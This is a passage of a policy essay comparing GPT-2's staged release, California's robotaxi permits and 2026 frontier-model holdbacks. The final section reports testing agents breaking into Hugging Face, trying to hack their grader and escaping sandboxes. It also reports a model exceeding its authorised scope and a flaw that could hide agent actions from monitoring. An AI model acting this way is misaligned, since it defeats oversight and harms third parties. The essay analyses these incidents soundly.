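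OpenAI cited the small gap in credibility between the two largest versions as a reason to release the largest. That was reasonable for the last step, but credibility had increased more between the 355-million-parameter and 774-million-parameter versions, and OpenAI had already released the latter in August. A developer that compares each version only with the one already public can approve a series of small steps that it might have refused as one large step.

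People can also find a story credible without being persuaded by it. Kreps and colleagues later reported that people largely couldn't distinguish GPT-2's text from human writing, but reading it did little to change their policy views. This makes the original worry about propaganda less pressing than it would seem from the credibility scores.

### Detection and extremist propaganda

OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's text. A simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates. By November OpenAI had a stronger detector, based on a different language model, RoBERTa, that was about 95% accurate on the largest version.

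An accuracy of about 95% is too low for a social media platform to rely on. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote 100 out of 10,000 posts and the detector correctly classifies 95% of GPT-2's posts and 95% of people's. It catches 95 of GPT-2's posts but also flags 495 by people, so about five in six of the flagged posts are false positives. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, the same platform would wrongly flag about ten posts. Users could also make detection harder by training the model further. The accuracy of one method that used GPT-2 as the detector fell from about 84% to 76% after OpenAI trained the generator further on Amazon reviews.

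Detectors trained on text from the smaller versions did worse on text from larger ones, while detectors trained on the largest version's text worked well for all sizes. Releasing small versions first therefore meant that outside researchers would be training detectors on the wrong text. OpenAI partly solved this problem in May by publishing large samples of text from all four versions, including the two it was withholding. Tests for bias carried over better between sizes. Solaiman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the two largest versions.

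Four outside groups studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. Kreps and McCain's work was one of these projects. Researchers at the universities of Oregon and Texas studied bias and detection. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained separate copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. They compared the distinctive vocabulary of the outputs and used software to group the outputs by topic. The outputs mostly matched the ideology each copy was trained on, with some lapses.

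The Middlebury researchers also tried a detector from GROVER, a fake-news project at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. In a small sample, it missed most of the generated extremist text but almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flags on posts from one network could justify suspicion. The study showed that extremists could make propaganda with GPT-2, but gave no evidence that any had.

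### Why nobody found misuse

OpenAI's staff looked for misuse by watching public forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, but saw no sign that anyone was writing code for it. Interest had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues think that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

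One explanation for how little misuse OpenAI found is that its caution worked, because people who might have abused the largest version couldn't get it from OpenAI. Another is that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth abusing. Solaiman and colleagues note that it was still difficult to produce convincing messages consistently without a lot of human supervision. People may also have misused the model without OpenAI noticing. Nobody had the comparison needed to tell these explanations apart, such as a similar model released all at once and monitored in the same way.

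The monitoring still provides some evidence about amateurs, who often ask for help or share their tools in public. It provides almost none about governments or sophisticated criminals, who have strong reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI acknowledged that such groups were hard to observe and said it couldn't devote significant resources to fighting them. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

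The evidence was also limited because, until November, it came mostly from the use of smaller versions, while OpenAI worried most about the largest. OpenAI could learn how the public would use that version only by releasing it, and it couldn't take the weights back afterward.

### How soon others caught up

Withholding a model delays misuse only while people can't get an equivalent elsewhere. OpenAI conceded in February that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It claimed only that its strategy would limit who could do so at first and allow more time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

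The GROVER team published its work in late May, after about two months on the project. GROVER's design was similar to GPT-2's, but it was trained on news articles, which made it better at writing fake news. The team initially held back its largest generator, but it emailed copies to researchers who asked and published the code for training one.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had built a copy of the largest GPT-2 model and intended to publish it. It had taken him about 200 hours and around $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, explained the risks to him, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that a habit of caution would matter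 for later systems. This persuaded Leahy to keep his copy private. The copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI announced the 774-million version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, announced a downloadable copy of the largest version. On standard tests it generally scored between OpenAI's two largest versions. The students had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it wasted, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than OpenAI's largest, which let users specify the style of the text, including that of an online conspiracy theory forum. The GROVER team released its largest generator the same month.

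Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed a malicious actor's access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. OpenAI's schedule lasted nearly nine months, so withholding the largest version achieved little in the last two and a half months. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI said publicly that it continued the schedule to give other researchers a test case of a complete staged release.

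Google's free computing shortened the delay. Its cloud team wanted researchers to show what they could do with its chips, and the GROVER and Salesforce teams used its service too. OpenAI's restrictions on researchers also encouraged copying. It offered the GROVER team a smaller version through a demonstration interface, without the weights, and the team decided it couldn't do its research that way. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2 but failed to get access. Giving more researchers access might have made the delay last longer, although each additional recipient could also have leaked the model.

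Several companies cooperated. Hugging Face, which then made chatbots, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, said they would follow OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought people exaggerated the danger of fake news. The chip maker Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. Their cooperation reduced the number of available copies, but one group publishing its weights was enough to end the delay.

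### Publicity, open research and precedent

Many academics objected from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among language researchers, who said the model was nothing special and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. Some also resented that journalists had tried GPT-2 before they could. Critics could also point to OpenAI's own results, which improved the record on one standard word-prediction test from 18.3 to 17.48 (lower is better). One critic joked that this 0.8 had made the model dangerous. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly warn about a new capability without also appearing to claim credit for it.

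Critics also argued that secrecy would hurt people working on defences. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen, one of the Brown students, said that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for identifying their own text. OpenAI's results weaken that claim, since detectors based on RoBERTa consistently beat detectors of the same size based on GPT-2. Researchers could also train detectors on the text samples published in May. But the complaint about access was still fair, because researchers couldn't freely explore what the withheld versions did with new prompts or further training.

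The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered the effects of the models they released. Clark told MIT Technology Review that people building much more powerful AI would need historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release wasn't particularly useful for a model so easy to copy but might be a useful example for later projects.

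The accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity and the defence that it was setting a precedent can both be true, because other laboratories can follow an example only if they hear about it. But the publicity also got potential abusers talking, and Leahy said that OpenAI's air of mystery had made copying the model more appealing.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's example influenced others. In early 2020 Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters and kept the weights private. The senior OpenAI employee attributed that decision to concern about the risks of generated text. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later became chief executive of Anthropic, which staged access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 by choosing its first users instead of publishing smaller versions.

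## Driverless taxis in California: permits in stages

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs permission from two state agencies, and each can withdraw its permission later. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the cars are safe on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates hired passenger transport, decides whether the company may carry passengers in them and charge fares. By contrast, OpenAI chose every date in GPT-2's release itself, and it couldn't take back a version once people had downloaded it.

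### The permits

Since September 2014 the DMV has issued permits for testing with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and can take over. Fifty manufacturers held one by February 2018. That month, PropertyCasualty360 (2018) reported that the DMV would soon offer two more types of permit, one for testing without a driver and one for "deployment", meaning service to the public. The mileage requirements below come from the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and the fare rules come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

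| DMV permit | Test miles before the next step (cars and other light vehicles) | Passengers, if the CPUC agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 50,000 | Free rides |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 | Free rides, with a passenger safety plan |
| Deployment | None | Paid rides; driverless service needs a passenger safety plan |

A permit to test with a safety driver is valid across the state. A driverless permit covers only the area and conditions that the company names, according to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency. These are called the "operational design domain" and can include roads, speeds, hours and weather. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, received the first driverless test permit in October 2018. Hawkins (2018) reported that the permit limited the cars to five towns in Silicon Valley, including the one where Waymo is based. In February 2022,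 the CPUC first allowed two companies to charge for rides with a safety driver, but neither could drive in heavy fog or heavy rain, according to Mondaq.

The DMV grants a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of injury. The rules don't define this phrase, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Since April 2026, companies have also had to submit a safety case, a document with evidence on at least 14 safety topics, for the DMV to evaluate.

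The required mileage can reveal only fairly common faults. If a fleet drives 50,000 miles without a serious crash, its true rate could still be as high as one serious crash in about 17,000 miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. No regulator would accept that rate, so the company has to show that its cars are safe in rare situations with simulations, engineering evidence and any further miles it chooses to drive.

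The CPUC's passenger safety plan covers, for example, how riders find the right car and reach a person who can help. CPUC staff check the plan but don't reconsider whether the cars drive safely. San Diego's transit agency protested in 2026 that stalled Waymo cars could block its trolleys and that cities should have a say in whether the service comes to them. In the CPUC's approval letter, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, Huneycutt (2026) ruled both complaints outside the scope of the review.

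Under the earlier rules, companies had to report less to the DMV during deployment than during testing, even though deployment could affect more people. SFMTA noted that test permits required reports of every crash and every "disengagement" from automated driving, while deployment permits required neither. The 2026 rules expand collision reporting and add reports on system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. The CPUC collects its own data, such as miles driven with passengers. It also requires notice of any collision within one day, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*.

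When the DMV suspends a permit, the CPUC's authorisation lapses automatically. The rules for resuming service are less clear. Under a 2018 CPUC decision, the commission must first determine that resuming is safe, while a 2020 decision only bars service from resuming before the DMV reinstates its permit. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal, would let CPUC staff reinstate a company that shows it has fixed the problem. The DMV's 2026 rules also give it options short of suspension, such as limits on fleet size, location or speed.

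### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reached paid driverless service before Waymo. According to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Cruise received the commission's first permit for free driverless rides in June 2021 and its first for paid ones in June 2022. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC approved paid driverless service in San Francisco for both companies, but Cruise lost its driverless permits 75 days later.

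On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. Cruise called the second collision unavoidable, but the car then stopped and moved off again with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop (Davina News, *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*).

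More test driving probably wouldn't have revealed this fault, because it appeared only after a collision that left a person under the car. Simulations or tests with dummies might have revealed it. A permit system based on miles driven gives a company little reason to run them, though the safety case introduced in 2026 could give it one.

In its first meetings with regulators, Cruise failed to disclose some details of the incident. It maintained that a video of the accident contained all the information they needed. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Self Drive News attributes the suspension to the incomplete disclosure.

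Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). They called the reliance on the video "fundamentally flawed" and blamed poor leadership and an "us-versus-them" mentality. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reported that the lawyers found no intentional deception.

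That last finding deserves some caution. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that both Cruise and General Motors were clients of the firm, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors. Still, the firm's criticism of its own client's conduct is hard to dismiss as a favour. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

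The DMV had the power to stop Cruise on the day of the collision, but it took 22 days to use it. A regulator that depends on a company for its facts can't act on them until the company discloses them. The 2026 rules partly address this by letting the DMV demand information about risky behaviour, though a company could still answer incompletely.

### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo added territory in four steps, which Huneycutt's letter lists.

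| Area | DMV approval | CPUC approval of paid driverless rides |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, and San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| Further parts of northern and southern California | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

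The last step opened 18 counties to Waymo and will eventually more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). The CPUC took about six and a half months to approve this step, compared with less than two months for each of the previous two. It wanted to know how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and what it does in an emergency, after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left more than 60 Waymo cars stranded in traffic.

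The same application covered a new vehicle, the Ojai. Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026) explains that Waymo carried passengers in the Ojai for free while the application was pending. The CPUC's review of that vehicle therefore delayed Waymo's revenue more than it limited the public's exposure.

The state's permit sets limits on Waymo's service, and Waymo decides how quickly to expand within them. After the August approval, it prepared to open in San Diego while it continued testing in Sacramento. In Mass Transit's *Waymo announces huge expansion across Bay Area, but when will it start?*, Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, said the pace would depend on performance rather than time. Waymo therefore expands in smaller steps than the state does in its permits, and it doesn't need outside approval for each one.

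Waymo treated freeways as a separate step. It had tested on California's freeways since at least August 2024 and opened them to passengers in November 2025, according to UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips*. In spring 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones in the Phoenix and San Francisco areas. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in late July.

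The corrections didn't work well enough. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and banned them from 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban lasts until Waymo proves it has fixed the problem. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in other states and said it would keep testing with specialists behind the wheel. In effect, it went back to the first step on freeways, while its driverless taxis continued to operate on ordinary streets.

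New entrants must attest to 30 days' experience on California roads before they carry passengers. Los Angeles's transport department had wanted companies to complete another 30 days whenever they add a new type of road, such as freeways. Baker's proposal, published two months before the ban, rejected this because existing operators already have on-road experience. The freeway incidents weaken that reasoning, since the cars failed to recognise a closed freeway despite years on city streets. But another 30 days would hardly have helped, as Waymo had already tested on freeways for about 15 months.

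### Crash figures and recalls

By August 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. A company spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that they had an estimated 94% fewer collisions causing serious injury than human drivers. The estimate is Waymo's own, and it depends heavily on which human drivers the company compares its cars with. A fair comparison would use crashes on the same kinds of road in the same cities and count injuries the same way for both groups.

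Serious crashes are also so rare that chance can noticeably affect the counts. In a hypothetical case, human drivers would have had 50 serious-injury crashes over some distance and robotaxis had 3, a 94% reduction. Even if the figure of 50 is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction runs from about 82% to 99%. The robotaxis would clearly be safer, but the estimate of how much safer would be imprecise.

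Raw crash counts are even less informative. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. That share mostly reflects how many of the state's driverless cars belong to Waymo, and it doesn't show who caused the crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

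A system can perform well on average and still have a serious fault in one situation, as in the invented example of Norrail's season tickets. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several had passed school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It issued another recall in May 2026 after cars drove into flooded areas. Investigators are also examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*.

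These faults differ from most human errors because the whole fleet shares them. In one incident, three Waymo cars drove into a construction site. Shared faults are also easier to correct, because one software update can improve every car, provided the update works.

### What the permits achieved

Cruise and Waymo passed the same reviews and received approval for San Francisco on the same day. Cruise had been ahead until then. Their outcomes later differed, probably more because of their software, caution and candour with regulators than because of the permit stages. It is hard to conclude more from only two companies.

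The record on finding faults early is mixed. Waymo was already carrying passengers when its problems with school buses, floods and construction zones came to light. Many other states let companies start with little supervision, according to Infobae, so they provide a rough comparison. The construction-zone fault appeared in both Arizona and California, which suggests that California's extra reviews didn't catch it. Those reviews weren't designed to test for every such situation, and the safety-case requirement came only after Waymo had started carrying passengers on freeways.

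There is a stronger case that the permits limited exposure. Because they specify where and how cars may drive, the DMV could remove freeways from Waymo's service six days after the Burlingame incident without stopping the rest. Waymo says the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. But the DMV's order protected road workers only in California, and workers elsewhere depended on Waymo's decision to restrict its own service.

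Many supporters of the service think the state is too slow. Of the 31 organisations and individuals who first responded to Waymo's last application, 29 were in favour, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several groups for blind people. Many argued that more driverless cars would mean fewer crashes and deaths. Delaying a useful AI system withholds its benefits, and in this case the loss is unusually concrete and can be roughly estimated.

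Suppose people driving in a city have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, and robotaxis would replace 2 million of those miles a month. Over a nine-month delay, people drive 18 million miles that robotaxis could have driven, and have 3.6 serious crashes on average. If robotaxis have 94% fewer, they would have had about 0.2 over the same distance, so the delay leads to roughly 3.4 extra serious crashes. If the reduction is 50%, it leads to 1.8. The number is lower still if many passengers would have taken a bus instead of a car, or if Waymo wouldn't have been ready to open there sooner anyway.

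The calculation supports faster approval for the kinds of driving that produced the safety record. Its support for faster approval on freeways is much weaker, because an average drawn mostly from city streets can't show that the cars are safer than human drivers around a construction crew at 65 miles per hour. A regulator that takes the harm from delay seriously could therefore let Waymo expand quickly on city streets and still keep it off the freeways.

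## Companies that held back their own models in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose to hold back several frontier models, under rules that they had written and could change. California's regulators, by contrast, could take driverless cars off the road without the company's agreement. Most of the evidence about the model delays comes from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. Both benefit from looking careful, and Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

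### From a test result to a release decision

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for handling a model that turns out to be dangerous. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses the "if-then commitments" in these plans. Under such a commitment, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards before going further.

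The developer first picks a worrying capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, and defines a threshold for it. Testers then try the model, often with its filters switched off because they could hide what it can do. If the model reaches the threshold, or the testers can't rule that out, the developer adds safeguards and asks people to attack them. Finally, someone senior decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

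The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

A test score therefore doesn't decide whether a model is released. People at the company that wants to sell the model must judge whether it crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Karnofsky accepted that the commitments of 2024 were often vague and poorly justified. He defended them as a first version that companies could try out and improve, since mature research on AI risk might take decades. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks.

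But a revision can also weaken a framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A worrying test result could now lead Anthropic to pause when it is far ahead but not when a rival is close, even though the model would be equally dangerous.

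The new version relies more on a public roadmap of safety goals with target dates. One goal, set in February, was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks in the filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of such jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was more specific than most promises in this field, but Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" of success and can modify its goals. The roadmap therefore sets targets without making release conditional on meeting them.

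### Claude Mythos Preview and its chosen users

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's partners by the software they maintain. On 7 April it named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source code before attackers had a comparable tool.

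The announcement described flaws that Anthropic's own staff had found with the model before the partners began their work. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement. Later in April, Mozilla reported that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found.

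These fixes are real benefits, and they didn't depend on any other developer's cooperation. But their number is a poor measure of attacks prevented, because nobody knows how many of the flaws criminals would have found or used. A fix protects only the people who install it. Anthropic's criterion also left out maintainers whose software it hadn't recognised as critical, or whom it hadn't thought of.

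Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. As quoted in Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, he said Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and a company that wants credit for restraint has reason to give a high one. The four-month delay was, however, about as long as the shortest estimate of how long staged release delayed misuse of GPT-2.

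Anthropic ended the hold in June by releasing Fable 5, which combined a Mythos model with safeguards. It had decided that Mythos 5, the version without safeguards, posed too great a cyber risk for the public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. After the release, public safety depended more on whether users could get past the safeguards than on who was on Anthropic's list.

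### GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but restricted its cyber capabilities. On 7 August, it said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, which in its framework roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI called it the company's first model at that level. The release began on 3 September, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

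Compared with a closed list like Glasswing's, this approach lets far more people use the model for everything else, but it also gives far more people the chance to look for a jailbreak.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, for a different reason. On 28 September, Reuters (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, meaning the systems it had permission to use and the actions it had permission to take. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that has permission to test one server for weaknesses might also attack a second one.

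Filters for malicious requests offer little protection against this fault, because the user's request can be innocent. Capability thresholds don't capture it well either, because a weaker model that oversteps its limits may be less safe to release than a stronger one that stays within them.

OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1, and it released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. The decision spared customers a model with a known fault, but it protected them beyond those seven weeks only if OpenAI had fixed the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra.

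### Harm before release

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked them to attack it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

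A decision about general release could not have prevented the damage, because the agents did it during the testing that is supposed to come before release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the model that escaped its sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, as unreleased. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. He fears that a more capable swarm could take control of computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months of his September essay. This is a forecast by the head of a rival company, not a finding about the July agents.

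In August, OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This training, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success, prepares the models for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's services, and used them to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and tightened its network restrictions. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after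 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Both pauses have therefore ended. They were short, but the second had a defined task and also benefited outsiders. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the problem, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

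OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had published a pilot review conducted earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the claim that training restarted safely rests largely on OpenAI's own account.

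### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development, and news organisations disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in general release. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reported a delay in training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported a six-week delay in the public release.

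In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced separate delays to training, internal use and release. The six-week training delay applies only to pretraining, the first and longest stage, and the model concerned does not exist yet.

| What Anthropic put off | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights |
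| Full internal deployment of a frontier model | During further testing | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were below the standard for more capable models |
| Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days after training | To limit how fast models help to improve their successors |

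StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the full passage on pretraining in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and Johnson quotes the passage on release and internal deployment. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the pretraining delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

Anthropic still had new products despite the pause in releases. According to Tech Trenches, Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. Customers missed some later launches, and Anthropic hasn't had to publish the dates of those launches.

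Anthropic says the pretraining delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, and that those staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure is hard to interpret because it could include many trivial faults. Work on alignment, the other purpose of the delay, is even harder to quantify. In his September essay, Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, whereas there is plenty to study in current models.

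Outsiders also have trouble telling a delay from an ordinary gap in the schedule. Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts.

To confirm the delay, outside evaluators would need to see the training schedule and other plans, and be free to publish what they find. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture places inside the company with "employee-like access". But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access falls short of that promise, partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property.

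### The 14-day wait

Anthropic already uses its models to help build new ones. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. The fear is that each model will speed up work on the next until people can no longer follow what is happening, a process called recursive self-improvement.

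Under the new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports. It can still use the model for alignment, security and safety work during that time. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may get longer. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

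The longer a developer waits before using a new model internally, the less time that model has to help build its successor. If the developer finishes a frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves each model 76 days to work on the next one, and a 60-day wait leaves 30. A 90-day wait leaves none, so the model can only help build the one after that. The developer continues to use its older models during the wait, so even a 90-day wait slows research without stopping it.

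Two weeks may be more useful for testing. If a model has learned to evade monitoring, its developer would want to know before letting it write training code for a successor. Because the wait restricts early internal use, it addresses the concern in *Beware delaying public deployment* that tests before public release come too late. However, the wait ends whether or not the tests went well, so from day 15 safety again depends on Anthropic's other rules and the people who apply them.

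The exemption is also hard to apply, because a better method for finding a model's mistakes can make the model both safer and more capable. Anthropic's staff decide whether a project counts as safety research, and they will face the most pressure to say it does when the newest model is much better than the last.

### After the stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The following week, the price dipped below the $83 that the first investors had paid. A listed company that delays its products has to explain lower sales to shareholders, who can compare it with its rivals every quarter. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

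The prospectus, filed on 26 October, also disclosed that Anthropic had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. This disclosure is stronger evidence than the essay that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. It also makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay after the listing to support its share price. It doesn't resolve Archimedes's objection, since a company can truthfully report a delay that does it little harm.

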